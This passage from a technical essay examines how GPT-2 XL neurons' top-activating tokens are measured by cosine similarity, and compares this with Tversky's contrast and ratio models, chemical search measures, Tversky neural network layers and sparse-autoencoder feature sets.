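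Anyone with the model's public weights could settle this quickly by computing the average cosine between random tokens. It is almost exactly the squared length of the average token embedding, once every embedding is scaled to length 1. A stricter baseline would use tokens about as frequent as those on the lists, since frequency also affects cosine.

### Groups of tokens within one neuron

If a neuron has several meanings, each might have its own range of activations. To test this, *Intra-neuronal attention* divided each neuron's hundred tokens into five groups, once by their embeddings and once by having a GPT-4 model sort them. Depending on the method and the layer, the groups' average activations differed significantly in only 18% to 31% of the neurons tested. The activation range of a typical group contained 4.5 to 5.1 times as many tokens as the group itself.

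Random groups would overlap about as much. If one draws 20 of the hundred tokens at random, the range from the least to the most activating contains about 92 tokens on average, or 4.6 times as many as the group. One can therefore infer very little about which group a token belongs to from its activation. Pichat and colleagues also split each list into quarters by activation. The average cosine between tokens in the same quarter rose from 0.349 in the lowest quarter to 0.393 in the highest in the first layer, and from 0.375 to 0.426 in the second. This is the same modest trend as before, and the geometry predicts it too.

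In *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2024) trace a neuron's categories to the neurons before it. They propose three factors. Priming is how strongly a token activates the earlier neurons, attention is how strongly those neurons connect to the later one, and phasing is whether the token activates several of them together. All three follow from treating the later neuron's input as a weighted sum of the earlier neurons' outputs. But in GPT-2 XL, a second-layer neuron takes its input from the whole residual stream, and the earlier neurons supply only part of that.

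Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, tested whether highly activating tokens belong to several categories at once. For each second-layer neuron, they took the ten first-layer neurons most strongly connected to it. Each of these ten defined a category, made up of the tokens on both its list and the second-layer neuron's list. They measured each token's average cosine similarity with the tokens in each category. Across 614 neurons, the ten most activating tokens scored 0.427 on average and the ten least activating scored 0.399. The most activating tokens scored higher in 78% of neurons, but the difference was significant in only 23%.

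A token that appears in a category also seems to have been compared with itself, which gives a cosine of 1. If a neuron has three categories of six tokens each, and the other cosines are about 0.4, this self-comparison alone raises the token's average cosine by about 0.03, as much as the whole difference. The comparison would favour the most activating tokens if they appear in more categories, as the priming factor implies.

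In the same paper, Pichat and colleagues found much stronger rank correlations, from 0.78 to 0.85, between activation and closeness to a category after averaging 612 neurons at each activation rank. As with the curve in their earlier study, the averaging removes most of the variation between neurons, so these figures don't describe a typical neuron. They also don't show that the most activating tokens belong to several categories, because a token with a higher cosine with the weights should be closer on average to the other tokens on the list.

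### Averages over contexts and early layers

Equal average activations constrain the input embeddings even less than the formula suggests. The derivation applies to two vectors as the neuron receives them, after the model has rescaled them, but the studies compare input embeddings and match tokens by their average activation over many contexts. A token that always produces an activation of 2 has the same average as one that produces 10 in a fifth of its contexts and 0 in the rest, although their activations are never equal. Context matters even in the first layer, because an attention layer comes before the neurons. Pichat and colleagues mention a GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to *together* only after *get*.

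The studies cover only 4% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, all in the first two of its 48 layers. Input embeddings are most relevant there, because the running vector has changed least. In later layers, tokens with very different embeddings could have similar running vectors in a particular context. *Intra-neuronal attention* acknowledges that using each layer's own vectors might reveal greater similarity among highly activating tokens. Each layer would then need its own baseline, because the similarity between random words varies by layer. In a 12-layer GPT-2, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* found that the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last.

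### Polysemantic neurons and Tversky's model

The list that mixes alcohol, sweets and countries is evidence of a polysemantic neuron because a reader can recognise the groups. A low average cosine is weaker evidence because it could also come from a neuron with a single meaning that accounts for only a small part of each token's embedding, as may be the case for the verb neuron. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to learn, for example from a sparse autoencoder, which properties of each token activate the neuron.

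Pichat and colleagues suggest that the most activating tokens are closer to a single meaning. This may be true on average, but in the mixed list *Finland* has an average activation of 2.62, *vanilla* 2.25 and *whiskey* 2.15, so looking only at the top of the list would not have separated its meanings.

*Denmark* and *vanilla* can both be close to the neuron without being close to each other, just as Jamaica and Russia both resemble Cuba but not each other in Tversky's example. Cosine allows this, so the low similarity between the tokens does not justify replacing cosine with the contrast model. The studies also do not test whether similarity depends on the order of comparison. They measure similarity between tokens only by cosine, so they cannot show that another measure would do better.

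The verbs are a better argument for using features. If "verb" were a feature, *delet* and *listens* would share it and could score higher than they do by cosine. But they would share it whichever token came first, so a symmetric measure such as the Jaccard index could also score them higher. To support Tversky's model specifically, a researcher would have to show that weighting the two tokens' distinctive features unequally predicts a neuron's activations better than weighting them equally.

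## What changes in a token ranking when the contrast model replaces cosine

Simple algebra shows that unequal weights on distinctive features can change a neuron's list of nearest tokens surprisingly little in the contrast model. They matter more in the ratio model.

### One neuron, many tokens

Suppose a neuron n has the feature set N, a token t has the feature set T, and f is additive. If the neuron is the subject, the contrast model can take the form

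S(n,t) = (θ + α + β)f(N∩T) − αf(N) − βf(T).

A list of nearest tokens keeps the neuron fixed and varies the token. The term αf(N) is then the same for every token, so removing it leaves the order unchanged, and so does dividing the rest by θ + α + β. The order depends only on

f(N∩T) − λf(T), where λ = β/(θ + α + β).

The three constants reduce to one, λ. A token's score rises by 1 for each unit of features it shares with the neuron and falls by λ for each unit of its own salience, which amounts to an item bias against salient tokens. A token with no features scores 0, so another token beats it only if the neuron shares more than a fraction λ of that other token's features. This is why the junk token ranked so high in the earlier example.

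For example, suppose every feature has a weight of 1 and the neuron has four features: "drink", "hot", "sweet" and "milky". The token *chocolate* has 15 features, including all four of the neuron's. *Latte* has six, including "drink", "hot" and "milky". *Sip* has only one, "drink". Their scores are 4 − 15λ, 3 − 6λ and 1 − λ, so the tokens can rank in four different orders depending on λ.

| λ | First | Second | Third |
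|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.11 | chocolate | latte | sip |
| 0.11 to 0.21 | latte | chocolate | sip |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | latte | sip | chocolate |
| above 0.40 | sip | latte | chocolate |

With θ = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, λ is 0.05 and *chocolate* comes first. The full contrast model also ranks *chocolate* first, with scores of 2.9 for *chocolate*, 1.8 for *latte* and −1.7 for *sip*.

### A symmetric version with the same ranking

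Now give both sets of distinctive features the same weight γ and keep θ = 1. Then

λ = γ/(1 + 2γ).

As γ grows from zero, λ takes every value from 0 up to but not including one half. So any asymmetric contrast model with λ below one half ranks all tokens in the same order as the symmetric model with γ = λ/(1 − 2λ). In the example, α = β = 1/18 gives the same order as α = 0.9 and β = 0.1.

If the neuron is the subject and α exceeds β, as the focusing hypothesis requires, then θ + α + β is greater than 2β, so λ is always below one half and a symmetric version always exists. Tversky's reasoning also suggests making the neuron the subject. When people have to name something similar to a given item a, Tversky treats the task as the question "What is a like?", with a as the subject of the answer. A researcher who lists a neuron's nearest tokens is asking much the same question about the neuron.

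Making the token the subject swaps the two weights, so λ = α/(θ + α + β). With the same constants as before, this raises λ from 0.05 to 0.45 and completely reverses the order. *Sip* now scores 0.7, *latte* 0.2 and *chocolate* −5.9. However, 0.45 is still below one half, and a symmetric model with α = β = 4.5 also gives the reversed order.

λ exceeds one half only when α is greater than θ + β. An unshared feature then lowers a token's score by more than an additional shared feature raises it. Suppose the token *cocoa* has three features, two of which the neuron shares. Its score is 2 − 3λ, compared with 1 − λ for *sip*, so *sip* ranks higher exactly when λ is above one half. An asymmetric contrast model with θ = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 puts *sip* first, which no symmetric one can do. A researcher would probably not want this ranking, because it favours tokens with hardly any features.

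Unequal weights are useful when one score has to rank both tokens for a neuron and neurons for a token. For a fixed token, the score ranks neurons by f(N∩T) − μf(N), where μ = α/(θ + α + β) if the neuron is the subject. A symmetric model must use the same value for λ and μ. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, λ is 0.05 and μ is 0.45, so the score hardly penalises tokens for having many features but penalises neurons heavily. A researcher who needs only the list of tokens, or who is happy to use a different formula for each list, gains nothing from unequal weights.

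All of this assumes that f is the same for every token. If feature weights change with each comparison, as in some of the human experiments, f(N) is no longer constant and the algebra fails.

### Where dot product, distance and cosine fit in

If vectors record features as ones and zeros, the dot product of two vectors counts the shared features, and the squared length of a vector counts its features. The contrast model's ranking becomes

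k · t − λ‖t‖²,

where k is the neuron's vector and t the token's. The formula also works for ordinary embeddings, though the analogy is looser there. Embeddings have negative entries, so two vectors can have "shared features" with a negative total, which Tversky's model doesn't allow.

At λ = 0, the contrast model ranks tokens by dot product. At λ = 1/2, it ranks them by Euclidean distance, because the squared distance is ‖k‖² + ‖t‖² − 2(k · t). Dot product and Euclidean distance, two of the three usual measures, therefore already rank tokens as a symmetric contrast model would. In the toy model with k = (2, 1), *juice* ranks first when λ is below 0.25, *coffee* when λ is between 0.25 and about 0.52, and *tea* when λ is higher. Replacing Euclidean distance with a contrast model that has the neuron as subject and α greater than β only reduces the penalty on long vectors.

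Cosine divides by length instead of subtracting it. On features that are either present or absent, as Albayrakoglu (2026), in *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)*, writes it out, cosine is the number of shared features divided by the square root of the product of the two totals. With additive weights, tokens for a fixed neuron then follow the order of

f(N∩T)/√f(T).

This gives 1.22 for *latte*, 1.03 for *chocolate* and 1 for *sip*. Replacing cosine with the contrast model keeps these three tokens in the same order when λ is between 0.11 and 0.21, or with θ = 1 and equal weights between 1/7 and 3/8. Smaller weights would put *chocolate* first, and much larger ones would put *sip* first.

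### The ratio model

With x for f(N∩T), the ratio model for a neuron as subject is

S(n,t) = x / [(1 − α − β)x + αf(N) + βf(T)].

Its reciprocal is

1/S(n,t) = (1 − α − β) + [αf(N) + βf(T)]/x.

The first part is constant, so the order of the tokens depends only on

f(N∩T)/[αf(N) + βf(T)].

Multiplying both weights in the ratio model, α and β, by the same positive number changes the scores but not the order. All symmetric ratio models, including the Jaccard index (α = β = 1) and the Dice coefficient (α = β = 0.5), therefore rank tokens in the same order. Unequal weights can produce orders that no symmetric ratio model can.

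| Token | Features shared | Neuron 0.9, token 0.1 | Both 0.5 | Neuron 0.1, token 0.9 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 4 of 15 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| latte | 3 of 6 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| sip | 1 of 1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The symmetric version ranks the tokens in the same order as cosine, and the two unequal versions rank them in opposite orders. When α + β = 1, the ratio model is a weighted harmonic mean of the fraction of the neuron's features that the token has and the fraction of the token's features that the neuron has. Gawron (2014), in *Improving sparse word similarity models with asymmetric measures*, points out this connection with precision and recall. Cosine is the geometric mean of the same two fractions and always weights them equally.

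In the ratio model, the neuron's own salience also affects the order. If the neuron had 30 features instead of four, but shared no more of them with these tokens, the symmetric version would rank *chocolate* (4/45) above *latte* (3/36). Neither cosine nor the contrast model would change its order. A polysemantic neuron with many features might therefore get a list weighted towards tokens with many features, simply because its other meanings make the denominator large.

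### One-sided neighbour lists

Neighbour lists can be one-sided under a symmetric measure even without hubs. For example, if three points lie on a line at 0, 2 and 3, the nearest neighbour of the point at 0 is the point at 2, but the nearest neighbour of the point at 2 is the point at 3. The distance between the points at 0 and 2 is the same in both directions, but the point at 2 has a closer alternative.

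The same reasoning weakens an argument for asymmetric similarity in people. People are more likely to respond to "leopard" with "tiger" than to "tiger" with "leopard". When Wendell Garner asked people to pick a pattern of dots similar to a given one, they usually picked well-formed patterns in response to poorly formed ones, not the other way round. A common explanation for word associations is that frequent words come to mind more easily, though this works less well when people choose from a set in front of them. Tversky added that the given item is the subject of the comparison, so the less salient leopard should be more similar to the tiger than the tiger is to the leopard.

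Someone naming the animal most like a leopard compares *tiger* with *lion* and other candidates, always with the leopard as the subject, and never has to judge how similar a tiger is to a leopard. Ordinary symmetric distances can make such answers one-sided. If the leopard were at 0 on a line, the tiger at 2 and the lion at 3, the tiger would be the leopard's nearest neighbor, but the lion would be the tiger's. Asymmetric similarity could also contribute, but one-sided answers alone don't show that it does.

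### Tests on words

Gawron tested unequal weights on nouns from the British National Corpus. Each noun's features were the grammatical relations in which it occurred, such as being the object of a particular verb. Frequent nouns have far more features than rare ones. *Boat*, the 682nd most frequent noun, had 1,057, and *dinghy*, the 6,200th, had 113.

Suppose *dinghy* and *boat* share 100 features and all features count equally. If the features unique to each noun have a weight of 0.5, the ratio model gives a score of 100/585 = 0.17, although *boat* has most of the features of *dinghy*. If the features unique to *dinghy* have a weight of 0.97 and those unique to *boat* have a weight of 0.03, the score is 0.71, compared with 0.29 for cosine.

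Gawron applied this idea to three versions of the ratio model that differ in how they measure shared information, always giving the larger weight to the rarer word. On a combined set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the best version's correlation with the ratings rose from 0.59 with equal weights of 0.5 to 0.71 with a weight of 0.97, compared with 0.65 for cosine. On a larger set of 353 pairs, the same version rose from 0.35 to 0.44, compared with 0.41 for cosine. The weight of 0.97 worked best on the first set, and Gawron concedes that it probably fits that set too closely. But all three versions improved steadily as the weight moved away from 0.5, and results were similar with a second parser, the program that extracts the grammatical relations. One of the three versions stayed below cosine throughout the main tests.

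The measure gives the larger weight to the rarer word, whichever comes first, so *boat* and *dinghy* get the same score in both orders. It is therefore symmetric in the sense of Tversky's axiom, even though its weights are unequal, and these correlations are not evidence that the order of comparison matters. The improvement comes from treating short and long feature lists differently. *Automobile* and *car*, whose frequencies are far apart, contributed the most to it.

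Gawron's second test is closer to the neuron problem because it keeps one item fixed. For each of the 10,000 most frequent nouns, the program found the nearest neighbour among all nouns, using one weight for the given word's features and another for the candidate's. A separate system based on WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, scored each neighbour's quality. For words ranked below about 3,500th in frequency, a candidate weight of 0.04 gave better neighbours than equal weights. For the most frequent words, a candidate weight of 0.8 was better, but its results got worse quickly as the words became rarer.

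The best weight depends on how many features the given word has compared with the candidates. A rare word's good neighbours are mostly more frequent than it is, and a heavy penalty on long feature lists removes them. By analogy, a neuron with few features should get a small weight on the token side, and one with many features should get a larger weight. In the example, the small weight would put *chocolate* first. This is a guess from word data, since Gawron did not test neurons and called even the word results very preliminary.

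Gawron also points out that one route to an asymmetric cosine leads nowhere. If one replaces the shared features in the ratio model with a dot product and f(A) with a squared length, and uses weights that add up to 1, the denominator for vectors of length 1 is

α × 1 + (1 − α) × 1 = 1.

The result is ordinary cosine for every α. Scaling the vectors removes the difference in size that the unequal weights would act on.

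### Tests on images

In *Learning Tversky Similarity*, Rahnama and Hüllermeier (2020) trained a ratio model to decide whether two images belong to the same class, such as "horse" or "mountain path". People had described each image with yes-or-no features like "saddle", "snow" or "clouds", and the model learned a weight for each feature. The paper compared the model with other measures, including cosine and Euclidean distance with learned weights.

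On the first of two collections, the ratio model was right for 83% of pairs, cosine for 81% and Euclidean distance for 65%. On the second, the figures were 81%, 78% and 76%. Rahnama and Hüllermeier kept α equal to β because belonging to the same class is a symmetric relation, so any advantage the ratio model has must come from feature matching.

They suggest that Euclidean distance did badly because it treats the absence of trees from both images as a similarity. With unweighted features, the squared distance is the number of features that only one of the two images has, so it is the same whether the images share twenty features or none. Cosine counts shared features and ignores those that neither image has, which may be why it came much closer to the ratio model. Replacing cosine gains only two or three percentage points here, even with features that people chose to be meaningful.

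### Tests in chemical search

Chemists have more experience with unequal weights than people who work on language models. They describe a molecule with a fingerprint, a string of bits that records which substructures it contains, and search a database for molecules that resemble a known drug. The known drug corresponds to the neuron, and the database molecules correspond to the tokens. IUPAC's glossary entry *Tversky similarity* defines the measure as asymmetric, with user-chosen weights for bits that only the reference molecule has and bits that only the target molecule has. The usual symmetric alternative is the Tanimoto coefficient, also called the Jaccard index.

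*Complexity effects in fingerprint similarity searching* (Wang, Geppert and Bajorath, 2009) traces the asymmetry in such searches to the number of bits set in each fingerprint. Complex molecules set more bits, which often gives them artificially high similarities. The asymmetry disappeared with a fingerprint that sets the same share of bits for every molecule.

In the ratio model, if f(T) is the same for every candidate token, αf(N) + βf(T) is constant and only the shared features affect the order. The same holds for the contrast model and for cosine. A researcher who described every token by the same number of equally weighted features would therefore get the same token list from all three measures, whatever the values of α and β.

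Wang and colleagues also report that very complex molecules make poor starting points for a search, and that randomly deleting some of the bits that represent them helped the search find more active compounds, even though it discarded chemical information. A mismatch in size can evidently do more harm than losing some features.

Chemists do not agree on whether unequal weights find better candidates. Horvath, Marcou and Varnek (2013), in *Do Not Hesitate to Use Tversky*, recommend Tversky's measure for searches that start from an active compound. *Electrostatic-field and surface-shape similarity for virtual screening and pose prediction* describes a program that compares molecular shapes with either the Tanimoto coefficient or a Tversky measure weighted towards the query, and notes that there is no general agreement on which is better. In the benchmark it discusses, the query's volume ranged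 from 0.3 to 1.7 times the average volume of the active compounds, depending on the protein, so weights that work well for one protein may work poorly for another.

Unequal weights are easier to justify when the purpose of the search determines them. *SyntheMol-RL*, a system for designing antibiotics, checks whether a proposed compound is new by computing the share of a known compound's substructures that the proposed one contains. Extra substructures in the proposed compound don't lower the score, because they wouldn't make a copied antibiotic more original. The corresponding score for a token is the share of the neuron's features that the token has, which is 1 for *chocolate*, 0.75 for *latte* and 0.25 for *sip*. The opposite score, the share of the token's features that the neuron has, is 0.27 for *chocolate*, 0.5 for *latte* and 1 for *sip*.

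### Conditioning on a third item

Two proposals from 2026 obtain asymmetry without giving distinctive features different weights. Albayrakoglu's Semantic Conditional Similarity is for cases where several source texts may have influenced one target text. Sources often share vocabulary, so an ordinary similarity score can give one source credit for words that also appear in another. Given two sources, the method removes the words they share from the first source and the target, then computes the cosine between what remains of each.

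For example, let the sources be {a, b, c} and {c, d} and the target {a, b, d}. Removing the shared word c from the first source leaves {a, b}, whose cosine with the target is 2/√6 ≈ 0.82. Swapping the sources leaves {d}, whose cosine with the target is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Cosine is still symmetric, but the score changes because the swap changes which words are compared with the target.

Suppose we compare the example neuron with a second neuron that has the features "drink" and "hot". Removing those features from the example neuron and the tokens leaves the neuron with "sweet" and "milky". *Chocolate* still has 13 features and shares two with the neuron, for a cosine of 0.39. *Latte* has four and shares one, for 0.35, so *chocolate* overtakes it. *Sip* has no features left, so its score is undefined. A list like this could help distinguish two neurons with similar ordinary lists by showing which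 tokens match the features that only one neuron has.

Tversky's asymmetry is between the two things being compared, whereas the asymmetry here is between two neurons competing to explain one token. Albayrakoglu makes the same distinction between changing the content of a comparison and changing its weights. The evidence so far is a demonstration with letters instead of words. Two of the three sources tied for first by ordinary cosine, at 0.375. Conditioning only broke the tie, with average scores of 0.386 and 0.313, though Albayrakoglu calls this a reversal. The averages also depend on which other sources are in the set, so adding a neuron could change every other neuron's token list.

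### Separate projections for source and target

The second proposal transforms a vector differently depending on its role. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Neural Convex Divergence Heads for Asymmetric Representation Learning*, work with directed relations, such as the one between *celery* and *food*. Their system learns one matrix P for items in the source role and another, Q, for items in the target role. It then computes a learned divergence, a measure that is never negative but may be asymmetric, between Px and Qy. In the simplest case this is half the squared Euclidean distance,

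D(x,y) = ½‖Px − Qy‖².

Reversing the pair gives ½‖Py − Qx‖², which is generally different, though the two are equal if P and Q are the same matrix. After training, the full version of the system gave a divergence of 0.16 from *celery* to *food* and 1.93 from *food* to *celery*.

Huang and colleagues measured direction accuracy, which is how often the correct order of a pair scores better than the reverse, and ranking accuracy, which is how often a true partner scores better than a randomly chosen one. On HyperLex, a set of word pairs like *celery* and *food*, direction accuracy was 39% for a divergence without projections and 90% for the same kind of divergence with separate projections, while ranking accuracy fell from 96% to 95%. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, direction accuracy rose from 65% to 83% and ranking accuracy fell from 99% to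 97%. On WordNet, direction accuracy rose from 79% to 84% and ranking accuracy stayed at 91%.

Ranking accuracy is the relevant measure for a neuron's token list because the neuron is always on one side of the comparison and the tokens on the other. In a test on citations between scientific papers, plain cosine had a ranking accuracy of 93%, compared with 87% for the separate projections. Cosine gives the same score whichever paper cites the other, so its direction accuracy was exactly 50%, but the separate projections reached only 55%.

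Training the projections also requires pairs whose relation is already known. For neurons, a researcher would have to pair neurons with tokens already known to describe them well. With the simplest divergence, the trained system would then rank tokens by Euclidean distance from the neuron's transformed vector, so any improvement in the list would come from the learned transformations.

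## Where the features for a neuron and a token would come from

The features of *latte*, *chocolate* and *sip* in the examples above are invented. Real neurons and tokens don't come with a list of features. To get one, researchers can either build a network that learns features along with its other weights, or train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find features in the running vectors of a network that has already been trained.

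### Features learned with the network

*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) introduces a network layer that computes the contrast model. The layer stores a feature bank, a table of vectors learned in training like any other weights, so nobody has to name the features in advance. A vector x has the feature f_k if x · f_k is positive, and the dot product measures how much of the feature it has. The salience of x is the sum of its positive dot products.

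To measure what two vectors, a and b, share, the layer takes each feature that both have, combines the two amounts and adds up the results. The preprint tests six ways of combining them, including taking the smaller amount, the product or the mean. It also tests two ways of measuring a's distinctive features. One adds up a's amounts of the features that b lacks. The other uses only the features both have and adds up the amounts by which a exceeds b.

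In the toy model, suppose the feature bank holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). *Coffee*, at (2, 2), has dot products of 2, 2 and 0 with them, so it has the first two features. *Cup*, at (−1, 3), has dot products of −1, 3 and 4, so it has the last two. If we take the smaller amount for shared features and the first option for distinctive ones, the shared part is 2, *coffee*'s own part is 2 and *cup*'s own part is 4. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

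S(coffee, cup) = 2 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.4

S(cup, coffee) = 2 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = −1.6.

*Coffee* has a salience of 4 and *cup* has 7, so *coffee* is more similar to *cup* than *cup* is to *coffee*, as Tversky would predict. But the difference is 1.2, while the formula for an additive f gives (0.8 − 0.2) × (7 − 4) = 1.8. The results differ because *cup* has 3 units of the shared feature, but the shared part counts only 2 and the third isn't counted anywhere. Using both options for distinctive features together would restore additivity here. Without additivity, the proof that a single constant λ decides the order of a token list no longer applies, so unequal weights could matter more in such a layer than in the additive contrast model.

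An ordinary linear layer outputs the dot product of its input with each column of a weight matrix. The Tversky projection layer instead stores prototype vectors and outputs the contrast score of the input against each one. At the end of a language model, the prototypes can be the token embeddings. The running vector is then the subject, and each token is a referent.

One such layer can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, which no single linear layer can do. Suppose the feature bank holds (1, −2) and (−2, 1). The input (1, 0) has only the first feature, (0, 1) has only the second, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) have neither. The first two inputs are then more similar to a prototype with both features, and the other two are more similar to a prototype with neither. Training does not reliably find a solution like this. With the best pair of measures for shared and distinctive features, 53%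 of 972 training runs learned the function.

### How the results changed between versions

The final version of the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The table compares its results with the preprint's. Accuracy is for recognising bird species in photographs. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. The fuller set of final figures comes from Papernotes' *Tversky Neural Networks*, an online summary whose figures match those in the paper's abstract and conference poster wherever they overlap.

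| Test | Preprint, ordinary layer | Preprint, Tversky layer | Final, ordinary layer | Final, Tversky layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, rest of network frozen | 36.0% | 44.9% | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Birds, whole network fine-tuned | 83.6% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| Birds, trained from scratch | 61.3% | 65.7% | 62.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-2 from scratch, one set of embeddings | 136.0 | 125.9 | 112.8 | 104.0 |
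| GPT-2 from scratch, two sets | 134.1 | 117.6 | 111.8 | 98.2 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned, one set | 20.0 | 20.5 | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned, two sets | 34.9 | 32.3 | 30.5 | 28.3 |

The first row matters most for explaining neurons, because it is the only one where the layer learns features for vectors that an existing network already produces. The preprint reported a gain of nine percentage points in this row, but the final version reports a small loss. The preprint's abstract used the gain as its image recognition example. The final abstract of *Tversky Neural Networks* instead uses the 2.36-point gain from the network trained from scratch.

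The GPT-2 results held up better. The final abstract reports 7.8% lower perplexity with 34.8% fewer parameters for a model trained from scratch. But the comparison favors the Tversky layers, because in the preprint 125.9 was the best validation result among more than a hundred Tversky variants, compared with a single baseline. Ten of the variants have the same layers and the same 8,192 features, and differ only in how they measure shared and distinctive features. Four of those ten beat the baseline.

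The parameter count also suggests that the smaller model has none of GPT-2's 36,864 neurons left to explain. The preprint describes the replaced parts as output projections in GPT-2's attention blocks, but those contain only about 7 million weights, and the model shrank by 43 million. Replacing each of the 12 feed-forward layers, which contain these neurons, with a Tversky layer of 768 prototypes would give exactly the smaller model's total of 81,140,007 parameters.

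In the trained networks, α was greater than β, which Doumbouya and colleagues take as agreement with Tversky's theory. This is weak evidence about how people judge similarity, because the layer always compares an input with a prototype, never the reverse, and the preprint has no comparison between the layer's scores and people's ratings.

The poster by Doumbouya, Manning and Jurafsky (2026) shows something close to a list of nearest tokens. For the features that *like* has and *love* lacks, the tokens include *alike*, *akin* and *resembling*. For those that *love* has and *like* lacks, they include *passion*, *devotion* and *romance*, along with *hate*. The shared features give *loves* and *adore*, but also the fragments *agre*, *arrang* and *comr*. A reader can make sense of most of this, and a dot product could not have separated the two senses of *like* this way. But the features belong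 to a network built around them. To explain neurons in an existing model, a researcher would have to learn features from its running vectors.

### Scoring a neuron with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. Its encoder turns a running vector x into a long list of numbers h_1(x), h_2(x), ..., nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as

x ≈ b + Σ_j h_j(x) d_j,

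where b is a constant vector and each d_j is a learned direction. Researchers call each number together with its direction a latent, and reserve "feature" for whatever property of the model the latent may capture. A latent is active when its number is above zero.

The latents active on a token can serve as its feature set. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put each word into the sentence "This is a ...", ran the model and collected the latents active on the word. If a word had several tokens, they pooled the latents from all of them.

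A neuron needs a different procedure, because it is a set of weights and not a running vector. One option is to put the decoder's formula into the neuron's own calculation:

k · x ≈ k · b + Σ_j h_j(x) (k · d_j).

Each active latent adds its number times k · d_j to the neuron's input, so we can say that the neuron has feature j if k · d_j exceeds some cutoff. Suppose the products are 0.9 for "drink", 0.6 for "hot", 0.5 for "sweet", 0.4 for "milky" and close to zero for everything else. With a cutoff of 0.3, the neuron has the four features of the earlier example. If *latte* has six active latents and three of them are among these four, then with θ = 1, α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and a weight of 1 for every feature,

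S(neuron, latte) = 3 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.8.

A researcher could instead feed k to the encoder, but the encoder was trained on running vectors, and doubling the length of k could change which latents it activates. A researcher could also collect the latents active on the neuron's top-activating tokens, but these would include latents that occur in the same text and have no effect on the neuron. The three procedures can give the same neuron three different feature sets.

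A latent whose direction is at right angles to k neither excites nor inhibits the neuron, apart from its effect on the length of x, but the contrast model still subtracts from a token's score for having it. The sum for k · x is therefore a better predictor of how strongly the neuron will fire. A contrast score would have to be useful in some other way, for example by picking tokens that mislead readers less.

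A TopK autoencoder keeps exactly K latents active for every vector, so α and β have no effect on a neuron's token list if all latents have equal weight. The same is true of the fingerprints that set the same share of bits for every molecule. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) measures the similarity of two tokens by dividing the number of active units they share by the number active per token, which is K in this design.

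### When one feature becomes three

Larger dictionaries often have several narrow latents where a smaller dictionary has one broad latent. Suppose a new dictionary replaces "drink" with "coffee and cocoa", "soft drinks" and "alcohol". The neuron responds to all three, so it now has six features instead of four. *Latte* and *chocolate* activate only "coffee and cocoa". *Sip* activates all three, because people sip every kind of drink. The ratio model in the table uses α = β = 0.5, and cosine uses the same yes-or-no features.

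| Token | Contrast before | Contrast after | Ratio before | Ratio after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| latte | 1.8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| sip | −1.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

*Sip* overtakes *latte* in the contrast model and goes from last to first in the other two measures, although the language model is the same. *Latte* is now penalized for not being a soft drink or an alcoholic drink. All three measures count features, so they depend on how finely the dictionary divides them. Cosine between the original vectors would not have changed.

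Giving each fragment a weight of 1/3 would bring the contrast scores to 1.63, 0.53 and −1.7 and restore the old order, but this requires knowing which latents are fragments of which original. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, weight each latent by its energy, the average square of its activation. In their idealised model of a split, each fragment takes over the original latent's activation on its own share of the inputs, so the fragments' energies add up to the original's. Using energy for f would then keep the total weight constant without the need to identify the fragments. It would also give a small weight to rare features, which may be the ones that best describe a neuron.

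A related fault is absorption, in which a general latent is inactive on inputs where a more specific latent covers the general meaning. Suppose the dictionary has a "drink" latent and an extra one for espresso drinks, and of the two, only the espresso latent is active on *latte*. Its direction includes the general meaning of "drink", so it also excites the neuron, which now has five features. *Latte* still shares three of them but lacks "sweet" and "drink", and its contrast score falls from 1.8 to 0.9, as if a latte were not a drink. A person reading the list of features would notice the mistake at once, but a program ranking 50,000 tokens would not detect it.

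### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Splitting is more of a problem because researchers have no agreed dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained in the same way learn different features, and Leask and colleagues, who compared dictionaries of different sizes and found no standard set of units. Two researchers could therefore apply the same Tversky formula to the same neuron, with the same α and β, and get different token lists because their autoencoders started from different random numbers.

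One can match the latents of two dictionaries by comparing their directions, the inputs on which they are active, or their effects on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two are independent. Two latents with identical directions may never be active together, and two that are always active together may have directions at right angles. One-to-one matching can also mislead when a latent splits. If it divides into three fragments of equal energy, each fragment's activations have a similarity of only √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 with those of the original, though the three together reproduce the original exactly.

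Their own method spreads the energy of each latent in one dictionary over its counterparts in the other, rather than forcing latents into pairs. It minimizes the total mismatch, with a small penalty that keeps the solution smooth. The total mismatch measures how much the dictionaries disagree, and each latent's share of it shows where. They applied the method to autoencoders for four language models that differed only in their starting values. In larger dictionaries, a substantial part of the disagreement came from latents with low energy. A yes-or-no feature set weights these latents as heavily as any others, so it gives full weight to many of the latents least likely to reappear in another training run.

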